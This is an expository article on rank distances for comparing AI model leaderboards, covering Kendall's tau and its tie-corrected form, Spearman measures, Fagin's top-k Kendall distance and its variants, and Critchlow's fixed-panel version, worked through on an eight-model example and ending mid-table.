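# Top-k Kendall tau and other rank distances for comparing AI model leaderboards

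## Leaderboards as orderings, and how Kendall's tau compares two of them

A leaderboard ranks AI models from best to worst by their score on a test. Many groups run such tests, each in its own way, and the same models often rank in a different order on different leaderboards. A rank distance measures how far apart two such orders are. The best-known measure of this kind is based on tau, a coefficient that the statistician Maurice Kendall published in 1938. To compute it, one takes the models two at a time and checks whether both leaderboards put the same one ahead. Later researchers, many of them working on search engines, adapted the idea to lists that show only the first few places.

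*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main ways of building a leaderboard. Crowdsourced platforms such as Chatbot Arena collect votes on head-to-head comparisons between models, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Benchmarks give every model the same questions and rank the models by a score, such as the share of questions they answer correctly.

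### Evaluation regimes

A score depends on more than the questions. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024) breaks a benchmark into five components: the task, the protocol (the rules for running the evaluation), the raw data, the ground truth and the metrics. Current models' scores also depend on the software around the models and on who or what does the grading. Here, an "evaluation regime" means one complete way of producing scores: the tasks, prompts, software settings, judges and scoring rule. A regime's ordering is its list of models from best to worst.

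Small changes of regime can change the ordering. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested 12 models across a grid of prompt templates, answer orders and scoring rules, and eight of them reached the top three under at least one setting. When an AI model does the grading, the regime also includes the wording of its instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), five paraphrases of the same prompt moved GPT-4o between first and third place among four models on a reading-comprehension task. Each entry on a coding leaderboard pairs a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. For models that appear on the SWE-bench coding leaderboard with several scaffolds, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median gap of 15.6 percentage points between a model's best and worst result, compared with 5.4 points between repeat submissions of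 the same pair. Language is also part of the regime, and *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared the rankings of 29 models on benchmarks written in a language with their rankings on translated substitutes.

### Why compare orderings and not scores

A Chatbot Arena rating and a percentage of correct answers have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Subtracting percentages from different benchmarks is not much more meaningful, because a harder set of questions lowers every model's score but may not change their order.

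The same thing happens when only the judge changes. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on 178 requests that real users had sent to a scientific AI agent, and had three AI judges score every run. On its scale, an 8 means work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. Zero, one or two models reached 8, depending on the judge. The order of the models was much more consistent across judges than the level of their scores, so the paper reports the ordering as the reproducible result and the level as a property of the measuring instrument. The exception is first place, which went to gpt-5.6-sol in the pooled scores but to claude-opus-5 under two of the three judges.

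Older evidence comes from image recognition. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web data to differ as much as possible from ImageNet. They trained the main architectures of the ImageNet period on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet, although accuracy figures do not generally carry over between datasets. The essay adds that this stability does not extend to benchmarks that pool many tasks into one ranking of language models. Agreement between orderings therefore needs to be measured in each case.

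Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the gaps between models. Adjacent models are one place apart whether their scores differ by a tenth of a point or by twenty points, so no measure computed from the ranks alone can distinguish the two cases.

### Counting pairs

Both orderings have to contain the same models. Two real boards rarely list quite the same ones, so the usual procedure is to keep only the models that appear on both, the model panel, and to renumber them from first to last. (Comparing two leading groups with different members takes a separate definition, the top-k Kendall distance.)

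A pair of models from the panel is concordant if both orderings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they put the two in opposite order. The Kendall distance, D, is the number of discordant pairs. A panel of n models contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so D runs from 0, when the orderings are identical, to n(n−1)/2, when one is the exact reverse of the other. As Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) note in *Comparing Top k Lists*, D also equals the number of swaps of adjacent items that bubble sort makes to turn one ordering into the other.

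Kendall's tau is the same count on a scale from −1 to 1:

tau = 1 − 2D / (n(n−1)/2)

Identical orderings have a tau of 1 and reversed orderings a tau of −1. Two unrelated orderings have a tau of 0 on average.

An example with eight models, A to H, illustrates all the measures that follow. Board one ranks them A B C D E F G H, and board two ranks them A E B F C D G H.

| Model | Rank on board one | Rank on board two | Places moved |
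|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| G | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| H | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A quick way to find the discordant pairs is to go down board two and, at each model, look for models further down that ranked above it on board one. B, C and D are below E on board two but were above it on board one, so B-E, C-E and D-E are discordant. C and D have also moved from above F to below it, which adds C-F and D-F. There are no other discordant pairs, so the Kendall distance is 5 out of a possible 28, and tau = 1 − 10/28 = 0.643.

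### What a value of tau means in pairs

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) derive a simple interpretation of tau based on the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. They wanted to know whether small language models can be used to predict which of several training datasets will produce the best large model. Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of dataset pairs that have the same order in the small-model results as in the large-model results. Other papers call this kind of measure pairwise accuracy.

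Suppose there are N pairs and no ties, and S of the pairs have the same order on both boards. The other N − S are discordant. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by N:

tau = (S − (N − S)) / N = 2(S/N) − 1

So tau is twice the share of pairs that both leaderboards order the same way, minus one. In the example, 23 of 28 pairs (82.1%) agree, and 2 × 23/28 − 1 again gives 0.643. Equivalently, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau)/2, which is the form Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) give in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*.

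Tau is worth converting to the share of reversed pairs every time, because the raw coefficient is easy to misread. A tau of 0.42 means that 71% of pairs agree and 29% are reversed, not that 42% agree. At a tau of 0.9, 5% of pairs are reversed, and at a tau of 0, half are. A single reversal also changes tau more when there are fewer models. Four models make only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 1/3.

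### One name for two quantities

"Kendall tau" can mean either a distance, which rises as two orderings disagree more, or a coefficient, which falls. Fagin and colleagues use the name for the distance, K, which is the number of discordant pairs. It is 0 when the orderings are identical. Most papers on AI evaluation use the name for the coefficient, which is 1 when the orderings are identical. The two example boards have a distance of 5 and a coefficient of 0.643.

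A raw distance of 5 is unlikely to be mistaken for a correlation, but a distance divided by the number of pairs can be, because it lies between 0 and 1. For the example boards, this normalised distance is 5/28, or about 0.18, which indicates fairly close agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* also reports 0.18 for its reading-comprehension task, but that figure is the coefficient. It corresponds to about 41% of pairs reversed, and the paper rightly presents it as severe instability. Readers can tell which measure an unexplained "Kendall tau" refers to by checking what value two identical lists would get, which is 0 for the distance and 1 for the coefficient. Below, "Kendall distance" always means the count and "Kendall's tau" the coefficient.

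### Ties

The formula so far assumes that no two models share a rank. On short tests they often do. The mathematics competitions that Hariri and colleagues used have 30 questions each, so a single run can produce only 31 different scores, and the study had 20 models to fit into them. *Gold vs. Translation* gives ties on small question sets as one of its reasons for using tau-b, the version of the coefficient that corrects for them. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, writes the formula in terms of four counts. Let S be the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant pairs, let T₁ be the number of pairs tied only on board one, and T₂ the number tied only on board two. Then

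tau-b = (S − D) / √((S + D + T₁)(S + D + T₂))

A pair that is tied on both boards appears in none of the four counts. Without ties, both brackets equal the total number of pairs, so tau-b equals tau.

Suppose board two had tied B and E for second place. The pair B-E is then neither concordant nor discordant. S is still 23, D falls to 4, T₁ is 0 and T₂ is 1, so tau-b is 19/√(27 × 28), or 0.691. The uncorrected formulas now give different values. 1 − 2D/28 gives 0.714 because it counts the tie as agreement, while (S − D)/28, which statisticians call tau-a, gives 0.679.

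The case for correcting for ties is clearest when two boards are identical, ties included. If both boards tie the same two of eight models and order the rest identically, tau-a is only 27/28, or 0.964, while tau-b is 1. However, tau-b doesn't convert exactly into the share of reversed pairs when there are ties. In the earlier example with a tie, where tau-b is 0.691, the conversion (1 − 0.691)/2 gives 15.4%, but the true share is 4 out of 28, or 14.3%.

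### Spearman's rho and the footrule

Two other measures use how far each model moved instead of comparing pairs. One is Spearman's rho, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n²−1)), where d is the number of places a model moved. For the two boards, Σd² is 22 and rho is 0.738. Squaring gives extra weight to a model that moves a long way, which is the other reason *Gold vs. Translation* gives for preferring tau-b. A rho from one paper should not be compared directly with a tau from another, since the same two boards here have a rho of 0.738 and a tau of 0.643.

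Spearman's footrule, F, adds up the number of places each model moved, without squaring them. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved that K ≤ F ≤ 2K, where K is the Kendall distance, and Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, add that the bound is tight. For the example boards in the table, K is 5 and F is 10, so F equals the upper bound. Completely reversing eight models gives a K of 28 and an F of 32, which is close to the lower bound.

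### Every pair counts the same

A discordant pair adds one to the Kendall distance whether the two models are at the top of the leaderboard or the bottom. Swapping A and B on board one lowers tau from 1 to 0.929, and so does swapping G and H instead.

Tau can hide even larger changes in the ranking. In the ordering B C D E F A G H, board one's leader, A, has dropped to sixth. A has changed places with five models, so there are five discordant pairs. The ordering A B C D H G E F also has five discordant pairs with board one, although the first four places are unchanged and only the bottom half is reordered. Tau is 0.643 in both cases, the same as for board two. The footrule is of little help because it is 10 both for the board on which A falls to sixth and for board two, on which A stays first.

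In one of its comparisons, *Gold vs. Translation* found something like the scrambled bottom half. The strongest models kept their relative order, but models in the middle and lower ranks often changed places, which lowered the overall coefficient. Brueckner and colleagues found nearly the opposite, a broadly reproducible ordering with first place in dispute. Search-engine researchers ran into the problem earlier, because few people read past the first results. Kumar and Vassilvitskii cite two earlier papers which argued that Kendall's tau is a poor metric for search because an inversion near the head of a list counts no more than one near the tail. Someone who uses a leaderboard to choose a single model is in much the same position as someone reading search results. Tau is 0.643 for both of the rearranged boards above, but one would lead that person to abandon A and the other to keep it.

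## The top-k Kendall distance for leading groups with different members

To compare only the tops of two leaderboards, we can keep the first k places of each, which gives two top-k lists. With k = 4, the two example boards become A B C D and A E B F, which share only A and B. The Kendall distance is undefined for these lists because it requires the order of every pair of models in both lists, and C is not on the second.

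Dropping the models that are on only one list leaves A and B, which are in the same order on both, so the distance is 0 even though half of the leading group has changed. Counting the shared models gives two out of four, but the count ignores their order, so a list would match its own reverse perfectly. Fagin and colleagues objected to counting shared models when they looked for a way to compare the first page of results from different search engines. Their method still compares the models in pairs, and it sets a penalty for pairs whose order one of the lists leaves partly or wholly undetermined.

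### Four kinds of pair

The models that appear on at least one list, here A to F, form 15 pairs. The penalty for each pair depends on where its two models appear.

1. Both models are on both lists. The ordinary rule applies, so the pair costs 0 if the order is the same and 1 if it is opposite.
2. Both models are on one list and only one of them is on the other. B and E are both in board two's top four, with E ahead. Only B is in board one's top four, so B must rank above E there. The boards disagree, and the pair costs 1. If the inferred order had matched the visible one, it would cost 0.
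3. Each model is on a different list. C is only in board one's top four and E only in board two's, so board one must have C ahead and board two must have E ahead. Such a pair always costs 1.
4. Both models are on one list and neither is on the other. Board one has C ahead of D, but board two's top four shows only that both finished below fourth place, in an unknown order. Fagin and colleagues call this a special pair and give it a fixed cost between 0 and 1, the penalty parameter p.

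| Case | Pairs in the example | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-B | 0 |
| 2 | A-C, A-D, A-E, A-F, B-C, B-D, B-E, B-F | 1 (from B-E) |
| 3 | C-E, C-F, D-E, D-F | 4 |
| 4 | C-D, E-F | 2p |

The top-k Kendall distance, written K(p), is the sum of the penalties over all pairs, which is 5 + 2p in the example. Fagin and colleagues call p = 0 optimistic because a pair then adds to the distance only when its order is certain to be opposite in the two lists. They call p = 1/2 neutral because the true penalty for a special pair could equally well be 0 or 1. Setting p = 1 treats every special pair as reversed.

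### The closed formula

Nobody has to list the pairs by hand. Let z be the number of models on both lists. Let I be the number of discordant pairs among those shared models. Let R₁ be the sum of the ranks, on the first list, of the models that appear only there, and R₂ the same sum for the second list. Then

K(p) = (k − z)((2 + p)k − pz + 1 − p) + I − R₁ − R₂

The formula adds up the four cases. Case 1 contributes I. Each list has k − z models that the other lacks, so case 3 contributes (k − z)². Those models form (k − z)(k − z − 1)/2 special pairs in each list, so case 4 contributes p(k − z)(k − z − 1) across the two lists.

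In case 2, a model that is only on the first list adds 1 to the distance for every shared model below it. The model at rank r has k − r models below it, and summing this over the k − z models found only on the first list gives k(k − z) − R₁. This sum also includes the (k − z)(k − z − 1)/2 pairs in which both models are unshared. Subtracting them leaves (k − z)(k + z + 1)/2 − R₁. The second list gives the same expression with R₂ in place of R₁.

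In the example, k is 4 and z is 2, so the first term is 2 × (9 + p), or 18 + 2p. A and B are in the same order on both boards, so I is 0. C and D have ranks 3 and 4 on board one, and E and F have ranks 2 and 4 on board two, so R₁ is 7 and R₂ is 6. The result is 18 + 2p − 13 = 5 + 2p, as before.

Because the ranks of the unshared models are subtracted, a newcomer that enters at the bottom of a list adds less to the distance than one that enters at the top. The distance between A B C D and A B C E is 1. The distance between A B C D and E A B C is 4, the number of places E would have to climb from fifth to first. Swapping two adjacent models across the cut-off adds as much to the distance as swapping two within the list, so a model that slips from fourth to fifth does not cause a sudden jump.

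### The largest possible distance

Two lists are furthest apart when they have no models in common. All k² pairs between the lists then cost 1, and all the pairs within each list cost p, so the maximum is

k² + pk(k − 1)

If two top-k groups share z models, the distance between them is at most k² − z(z + 1)/2 + p(k − z)(k − z − 1). This limit falls as z grows. For k = 4, it is 16 + 12p when the groups share no models.

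Fagin and colleagues divide the distance by its maximum, which occurs when the lists are disjoint, to get a number between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives 5/16, or 0.31, with p = 0, and 6/22, or 0.27, with p = 1/2. Raising p increases the distance here but lowers the normalised distance, because the maximum grows proportionally more. Only 2 of the example's 15 pairs are special, compared with 12 of the 28 pairs from two disjoint lists of four.

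Their search-engine data give a sense of the scale. They sent 750 real queries to seven search engines, took the top 50 results from each, and averaged the normalised distance between each pair of engines, with p = 0. AOL Search and MSN Search, which drew partly on the same supplier's data, were 0.28 apart. AltaVista and NorthernLight, which each had their own index and ranking method, were 0.93 apart.

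The value of p also determines how much a reshuffle counts relative to a change of members. The table compares A B C D with three other lists and gives the normalised distance in brackets.

| Second list | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A E B F (two new members) | 5 (0.31) | 6 (0.27) | 7 (0.25) |
| D C B A (same members, reversed) | 6 (0.38) | 6 (0.27) | 6 (0.21) |
| Four new members | 16 (1) | 22 (1) | 28 (1) |

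With p = 0, the reversed list is further from A B C D than the list with two new members. With p = 1/2 the two are equally far away, and with p = 1 the reversed list is nearer. The choice of p can therefore change which of two regimes departs more from a baseline.

Fagin and colleagues offer one criterion for choosing p. They think a complete reversal of the same members should fall about halfway between identical lists and disjoint ones. As k grows, the normalised distance of a reversal approaches 1/2 with p = 0, 1/3 with p = 1/2 and 1/4 with p = 1, which favours p = 0. Whether halfway is right depends on the use. If any of the leading models would do, a reversal among them may matter much less than many of them being replaced by other models, and a larger p reflects that better.

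Leaving out the special pairs avoids having to choose p. Fagin and colleagues derive such a measure from a statistic by Leo Goodman and William Kruskal. It is the share of disagreements among the pairs whose order is known from both lists, which in the example is 5 out of 13, or 0.38. But the measure equals 1 both for a complete reversal and for two lists with nothing in common, while p = 0 gives them clearly different values.

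*An information measure for comparing top k lists* (2013) criticises K(p) for being sensitive to both p and the number of unshared items. The first criticism is fair, as the table shows. But sensitivity to unshared items seems to be something a user would usually want, and the models' order still affects the distance. With p = 0, the distance between two top-10 lists that share five models can be anywhere from 25 to 85, out of a maximum of 100. It is 25 when the shared models take the first five places in both lists in the same order, and 85 when they take the last five places in opposite orders.

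### Filling in the missing ranks

The labels "optimistic" and "neutral" have an exact meaning. Suppose someone completed each list by adding the missing models below the cut-off. A B C D could continue with E F or F E, and A E B F could continue with C D or D C. That makes four combinations of completed lists, and each has an ordinary Kendall distance:

| | A E B F C D | A E B F D C |
|---|---|---|
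| A B C D E F | 5 | 6 |
| A B C D F E | 6 | 7 |

The smallest of these distances is 5, which is K(0). Fagin and colleagues prove that the smallest distance equals K(0) for any two top-k lists. The first three kinds of pair have the same order in every completion, so their penalties are fixed. Only the special pairs can change order, and putting C and D in board one's order and E and F in board two's order gives every special pair a penalty of 0.

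The four distances average 6, which is K(1/2). Each completion with C ahead of D has a matching one with D ahead of C, so if all completions are equally likely, a special pair is discordant half the time and adds 1/2 to the distance on average.

The Hausdorff distance is also 6, a result that Fagin and colleagues found somewhat surprising. It measures the distance between two sets, here the sets of all completions of each list. It is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. The completion of board one's list that is furthest from board two's set is A B C D F E, which reverses board two's order of E and F. The nearest completion of board two's list is A E B F C D, at a distance of 6. Starting from board two's side also gives 6.

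In general, the worst completion of one list makes all the special pairs from the other list discordant. The nearest completion of the other list then makes all the special pairs from the first list concordant. Both lists have the same number of special pairs, so half of these pairs add 1 to the distance and half add 0, which gives the same total as adding 1/2 for each.

### Where the triangle inequality fails

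A metric is a distance that is symmetric, is 0 only between identical things, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from X to Z is never longer than going through Y. The Kendall distance between complete orderings is a metric, but K(p) is not a metric for any value of p.

Fagin and colleagues prove it with three top-2 lists: (1,2), (1,3) and (3,4).

- From (1,2) to (1,3) the distance is 1, because models 2 and 3 are each on only one list.
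- From (1,3) to (3,4) it is 2. Model 1 is ahead of 3 on the first list but must be behind it on the second, and models 1 and 4 are each on only one list.
- From (1,2) to (3,4) it is 4 + 2p, the maximum for k = 2.

The two short steps add up to 3, which is less than 4 + 2p even when p is 0. This happens because each comparison covers only the models on its own two lists. Model 2 is on neither list in the second step, so that step includes no pairs containing model 2, while the direct comparison includes three.

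*An LSH Index for Computing Kendall's Tau over Top-k Lists* (2014), which uses K(0) to search for similar lists, notes the same limitation. It matters more for clustering many regimes or inferring one distance from two others than for comparing two given leaderboards, whose distance can be computed directly.

Fagin and colleagues show that this failure is limited, because K(p) is a near metric for every p. They call a distance a near metric if there is a constant c, the same for every k, such that the direct distance between two lists is at most c times the total length of any route between them through other lists. Their proof compares K(p) with a version of Spearman's footrule that puts every missing model at place k + 1. This footrule is a true metric, and in the example it is 8.

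Their inequalities imply that c is at most 4 when p = 0, though they describe the bounds as loose. Even so, the guarantee does little to limit moderate distances. If two regimes are each 0.3 from a third on the normalised scale, a factor of 4 limits the distance between them to 2.4, but no normalised distance can exceed 1.

### Constant factors

Fagin and colleagues go further and put K(p) for every p, together with several versions of the footrule, into one equivalence class. Two measures are equivalent if each is always within a constant multiple of the other, with constants that do not depend on k. For two values of p, with p′ the larger, the relation is

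K(p) ≤ K(p′) ≤ ((1 + p′)/(1 + p)) K(p)

Raising p from 0 to 1/2 can therefore increase the distance by at most half, and raising p from 0 to 1 can at most double it. In the example, the distance rises by a fifth, from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 1/2, and reaches 7 at p = 1.

They conclude that a user needs to choose only an equivalence class, and that the choice of measure within it is secondary. This is reasonable for their problem, which was to merge several ranked lists into one consensus list with the smallest total distance to all of them. Finding that list is intractable (NP-hard) for the Kendall versions, but a fast method finds it for the footrule that places missing items at a fixed position. Because the measures are equivalent, the list found with the footrule also has a total K(p) distance within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

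A constant factor is a much bigger problem when comparing two published numbers. If one paper reports 0.31 and another 0.27, the second pair of leaderboards may look closer, but these are the values for the same two lists with different p. Fagin and colleagues enumerated every top-10 list that can be drawn from 20 items and measured how much uncertainty remained about one normalised distance, to two digits, once another was known. Knowing K(0) left nearly half a digit of uncertainty about K(1/2), equivalent to guessing among about three equally likely values, so the two distances are closely related but not interchangeable.

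The choice of denominator can change the distance more than the choice of p. *Parameter-free Structural Diversity Search* (2019), a study of rankings in networks, sets p = 1 and divides by the number of pairs among all the models on the two lists, instead of by the maximum distance for disjoint lists. The two denominators are equal only when the lists are disjoint. A B C D and A E B F have 15 pairs, so the normalised distance is 7/15, or 0.47, while dividing by the maximum gives 0.25. A B C D and its reverse have only six pairs, all discordant, so the distance is 1, while dividing by the maximum gives 0.21. Both methods use a scale from 0 to 1, and a paper using either could accurately describe its result as a normalised Kendall distance with p = 1.

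### Leaderboards are not search results

Fagin and colleagues assumed that nobody knows the full set of items the two lists are drawn from. That was realistic for search engines, since an outsider could not tell how many pages an engine had indexed or how it ranked the ones it did not show. A leaderboard usually shows the rank of every model it includes, which changes two things.

Cases 2 and 3 rely on the inference that a model missing from the top k ranks below every model in it. This inference was never quite safe for search engines, because an engine might not have indexed the page at all. Fagin and colleagues could not tell from the distances why AltaVista and NorthernLight were so far from all the other engines. They suggested that the two either covered very different parts of the web or used ranking methods unrelated to the others'.

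On a leaderboard the same confusion arises if a model is absent because nobody ran it. Suppose E came out after board one had closed. B-E, C-E and D-E would still each add 1 to the distance, although board one contains no information about E. Restricting both boards to the model panel before cutting them off at k fixes this. Without E, the top-4 lists are A B C D and A B F C, and the distance drops from 5 + 2p to 2. Cutting first and checking for missing models afterwards would not give this result, because C enters board two's top four only if E is removed before the cut.

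The full boards also show the order within the special pairs. Board two ranks C fifth and D sixth, and board one ranks E fifth and F sixth. Both pairs are in the same order on both boards, so each adds 0 and the distance is 5, with no need for a penalty parameter. If board two had ranked D fifth and C sixth instead, the distance would have been 6. K(0) would be 5 and K(1/2) would be 6 in either case, because p replaces an order that the reader could look up.

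The neutral penalty of 1/2 is probably too high for leaderboards that broadly agree. It is right on average if half of the special pairs are reversed, as would be expected in unrelated orderings. On the two example boards, only 18% of all pairs are reversed. The rate for special pairs may be different, because models that cross the cut-off may well be less stable than the rest.

There are still reasons to use p. Some boards publish only their first ten places. Someone may also want to exclude differences below the cut-off because they are mostly noise. And figures meant to be comparable with those from earlier studies have to be computed in the same way. Otherwise, counting the actual discordant pairs among the models in either top k uses more of the data, and the result always lies between K(0) and K(1). This is a different calculation from K(p), though, and one of several that could be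 called "top-k tau", so a paper that uses it needs to define it. It also fails the triangle inequality. With the complete orderings 1 2 3 4, 1 3 2 4 and 3 4 1 2, cut at two, the distance is again 1 from the first to the second, 2 from the second to the third, and 4 from the first to the third.

Small panels also cause a problem with normalisation. Two top-5 lists from a panel of eight models must share at least two models, so they can never reach the maximum distance of 25 + 20p for disjoint lists. Their largest possible distance is 22 + 6p, so with p = 1/2 their normalised distance is at most about 0.71.

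### Critchlow's version for a known set of models

Critchlow's *Metrics on Partially Ranked Data* (1985) covers the case of a known panel, where each judge lists k favourites out of n items. It uses the same Hausdorff distance as above, except that the completions cover all n items, not just those on the two lists. Fagin and colleagues point out that fixing the set in advance is enough to make this distance a metric.

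*Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings* (Bansal and Fernández-Baca, 2008) gives a simple way to compute the top-k Kendall distance. The method treats all the models outside a board's top k as tied, then counts pairs as tau-b does. D is the number of discordant pairs, T₁ is the number of pairs tied only on the first board, and T₂ is the number tied only on the second. The Hausdorff distance is D plus the larger of T₁ and T₂, and the fixed-set version of K(p) is D + p(T₁ + T₂). For two lists of the same length, T₁ and T₂ are equal, so the Hausdorff distance again equals the version with p = 1/2.

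The example boards become A B C D and A E B F, each followed by a four-way tie. The discordant pairs are the same five as before. C-D, C-G, C-H, D-G and D-H are tied only on board two, and E-F, E-G, E-H, F-G and F-H are tied only on board one. G-H is tied on both and adds nothing to the distance. With a penalty parameter p, the distance is 5 + 10p. In Critchlow's version it is 10, compared with 6 when only the models on the two lists count.

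With a fixed set, whether the distance is a metric depends on p. Cicirello (2019), in *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance*, reports that Fagin and four co-authors proved in 2006 that it is a metric for p from 1/2 to 1, and only a near metric for smaller positive values. The three top-2 lists from before show why p must be at least 1/2 for a metric. If models 1 to 4 are the whole set, the two short steps become 1 + 2p and 2 + 2p, while the direct distance is still 4 + 2p. The steps add up to 3 + 4p, which is at least 4 + 2p exactly when p is 1/2 or more.

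According to Cicirello, the fixed-set version with p = 0 is not strictly a distance, because it can be 0 for two different rankings. For instance, a ranking that ties every model is at distance 0 from every other ranking. The distance between two different top-k lists of the same length is never 0, because the lists always put at least one pair of models in opposite order.

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) uses the fixed-set form with p = 0.5 to compare rankings of strategies, with ties allowed. "Kendall distance with p = 0.5" alone could mean either this form or the one for lists from an unknown set, which give distances of 10 and 6, respectively, for the example boards.

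Critchlow's distance is a metric, but it depends on models that neither board has in its top k. Each of these models adds k − z to the distance, because it is tied with the unshared models on one board and below them on the other. In the example, each adds 2. With the same two top-4 lists but 100 models instead of eight, the distance is 194.

Dividing by the maximum, which is k(2n − k − 1)/2 when n is at least 2k, does not remove the effect. The normalised distance is 10/22, or 0.45, with eight models and 194/390, or 0.497, with 100. As the panel grows, it approaches (k − z)/k, the share of the top k that the two boards do not have in common. But the normalised distance for a complete reversal of the top four falls from 0.27 with eight models to 0.015 with 100. On a long leaderboard, Critchlow's distance is therefore close to the simple count of shared members that Fagin and colleagues set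 out to improve on.

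## Other calculations reported as "top-k tau"

The "top-k tau" reported in a paper is often an ordinary Kendall's tau, ranging from −1 to 1, computed on a selection of the leading models. There are at least five ways to select them, which give values from 0.318 to 1 on the two example boards with k = 4. Two of these ways need a reference board, which here is board one.

- (a) Reference-list tau keeps the reference board's top k. A, B, C and D have the same order on board two, so it is 1.
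- (b) Other-list tau keeps the other board's top k. Board two has A E B F, and board one ranks the same four A B E F. One of the six pairs is discordant, so it is 1 − 2/6, or 0.667.
- (c) Shared-list tau keeps only the models in both top-k lists. These are A and B, a single concordant pair, so it is 1.
- (d) Union tau keeps the models in either list and takes their order from the full boards. A to F form 15 pairs, of which five are discordant, so it is 1 − 10/15, or 0.333.
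- (e) Tied-tail tau keeps the whole panel, gives every model outside a board's top k the same last rank, and then applies the tau-b formula. Twelve pairs are concordant, five are discordant, and five are tied on each board alone, so it is (12 − 5)/22, or 0.318.

The table adds the ordering B C D E F A G H, on which board one's leader has dropped to sixth.

| Measure, compared with board one | A E B F C D G H (board two) | B C D E F A G H |
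|---|---|---|
| (a) Reference-list tau | 1 | 0 |
| (b) Other-list tau | 0.667 | 1 |
| (c) Shared-list tau | 1 | 1 |
| (d) Union tau | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| (e) Tied-tail tau | 0.318 | 0.5 |
| Normalised top-k Kendall distance, p = 0 (0 means identical) | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Top-4 overlap | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Jaccard overlap | 2 of 6 | 3 of 5 |

Tau over all eight models is 0.643 in both columns. Board two is closer to board one by reference-list tau and union tau, but the other ordering is closer by other-list tau, tied-tail tau, the top-k Kendall distance and both overlaps.

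### Keeping one board's top k

Reference-list tau ignores every model that enters the top k from below. E and F rank second and fourth on board two, but moving them anywhere else on it would not change the result. Even on the board E F G H A B C D, where the top four models are all new, reference-list tau is 1.

Other-list tau omits models that fall out of the top k. When A falls to sixth, it leaves that board's top four, so the calculation covers only B, C, D and E, which have kept their order. Swapping the roles of the two boards therefore changes tau from 0 to 1 on the same data.

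The asymmetry is easier to defend when one ordering is more likely to be right, as when human graders produced one and an AI grader the other. *BenchBench*, a tool for comparing benchmarks, uses reference-list tau. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) makes a similar cut when comparing human and AI assessors' rankings of 75 search systems. Tau was 0.89 for all 75, but some systems were so weak that any evaluation would put them near the bottom. Without the bottom 15, tau fell to 0.84. The second figure is reference-list tau if the human ranking determines which 15 to drop, and other-list tau if the AI ranking does.

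Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, fill the gap in reference-list tau by adding a second term. They study algorithms that repeatedly choose a task and two AI agents to test on it, and update a ranking of the agents after each result. To measure the error in a ranking, they first take the true top k and count the discordant pairs among them, divided by the number of pairs. This is the distance form of reference-list tau. They then add the identification error, the share of the true top k that is missing from the estimated top k. With m agents, the total is

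error = α × identification error + (1 − α) × normalised distance, where α = (m − k)/(m − 1)

The error depends only on identification when k = 1 and only on order when k = m. If board one is the truth, board two has an identification error of 1/2 and a distance of 0, so with α = 4/7 its error is 0.286. The board with four new leaders has an error of 0.571, although reference-list tau alone would show perfect agreement. Because α depends on m, the error also depends on the size of the panel, and adding 12 agents ranked below these eight would raise board two's error to 0.421.

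In their test with eight agents and 57 Atari games, the choice of k changed how two simple methods compared. One tests agents at random and averages their scores after rescaling each game's scores to a common range. The other mostly tests agents that look strong or have had few tests. Over 10,000 rounds, both had an average error of 0.242 for k = 3. For k = 8, which is the ordinary normalised Kendall distance, the average error was 0.260 for the first method and 0.074 for the second.

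### Keeping only the shared models

Shared-list tau can be computed from the two published lists alone, which probably explains its appeal. But the fewer models the lists share, the fewer pairs it compares. With two shared models, tau can only be 1 or −1, and with one it is undefined because there are no pairs.

In *Using Kendall's tau to compare recommendations*, the data scientist Rogier van der Geer shows this with lists of five fruits. Two lists that share only apple and kiwi have a tau of 1 if those two fruits are in the same order in both. Averaging shared-list tau over many comparisons also means dropping the undefined cases, which are the ones where the leading groups have least in common.

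### Keeping the union

Union tau includes the models that enter and leave, with their real ranks. Its problem is that the number of pairs changes with the number of shared models. When A falls to sixth, four pairs are discordant, compared with five on board two. But the union has only five models and ten pairs, so the share of discordant pairs rises from 33% to 40% and tau falls.

A union tau of 0 also doesn't mean that the orderings are unrelated. Like the top-k Kendall distance, union tau always counts a pair as discordant if one model is only in the first board's top k and the other is only in the second's. On a long leaderboard, two unrelated orderings rarely share any of their top four models, and union tau then averages about −0.57. The other four versions average 0 for unrelated orderings, wherever they are defined.

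Union tau can be higher when four new models replace the top four than when the same four are reordered. It is −1 if the same four appear in reverse order, but can be as high as −0.14 if all four are replaced.

### Tying everything below the cut-off

Tied-tail tau depends on how many weak models the leaderboards list. The table compares the top four A, B, C, D with three other top fours, on panels of different sizes.

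| Second top four | 6 models | 8 models | 20 models | Limit for a very long board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A E B F | 0.214 | 0.318 | 0.443 | 0.5 |
| D C B A | 0.143 | 0.455 | 0.829 | 1 |
| Four new models | not possible | −0.727 | −0.229 | 0 |

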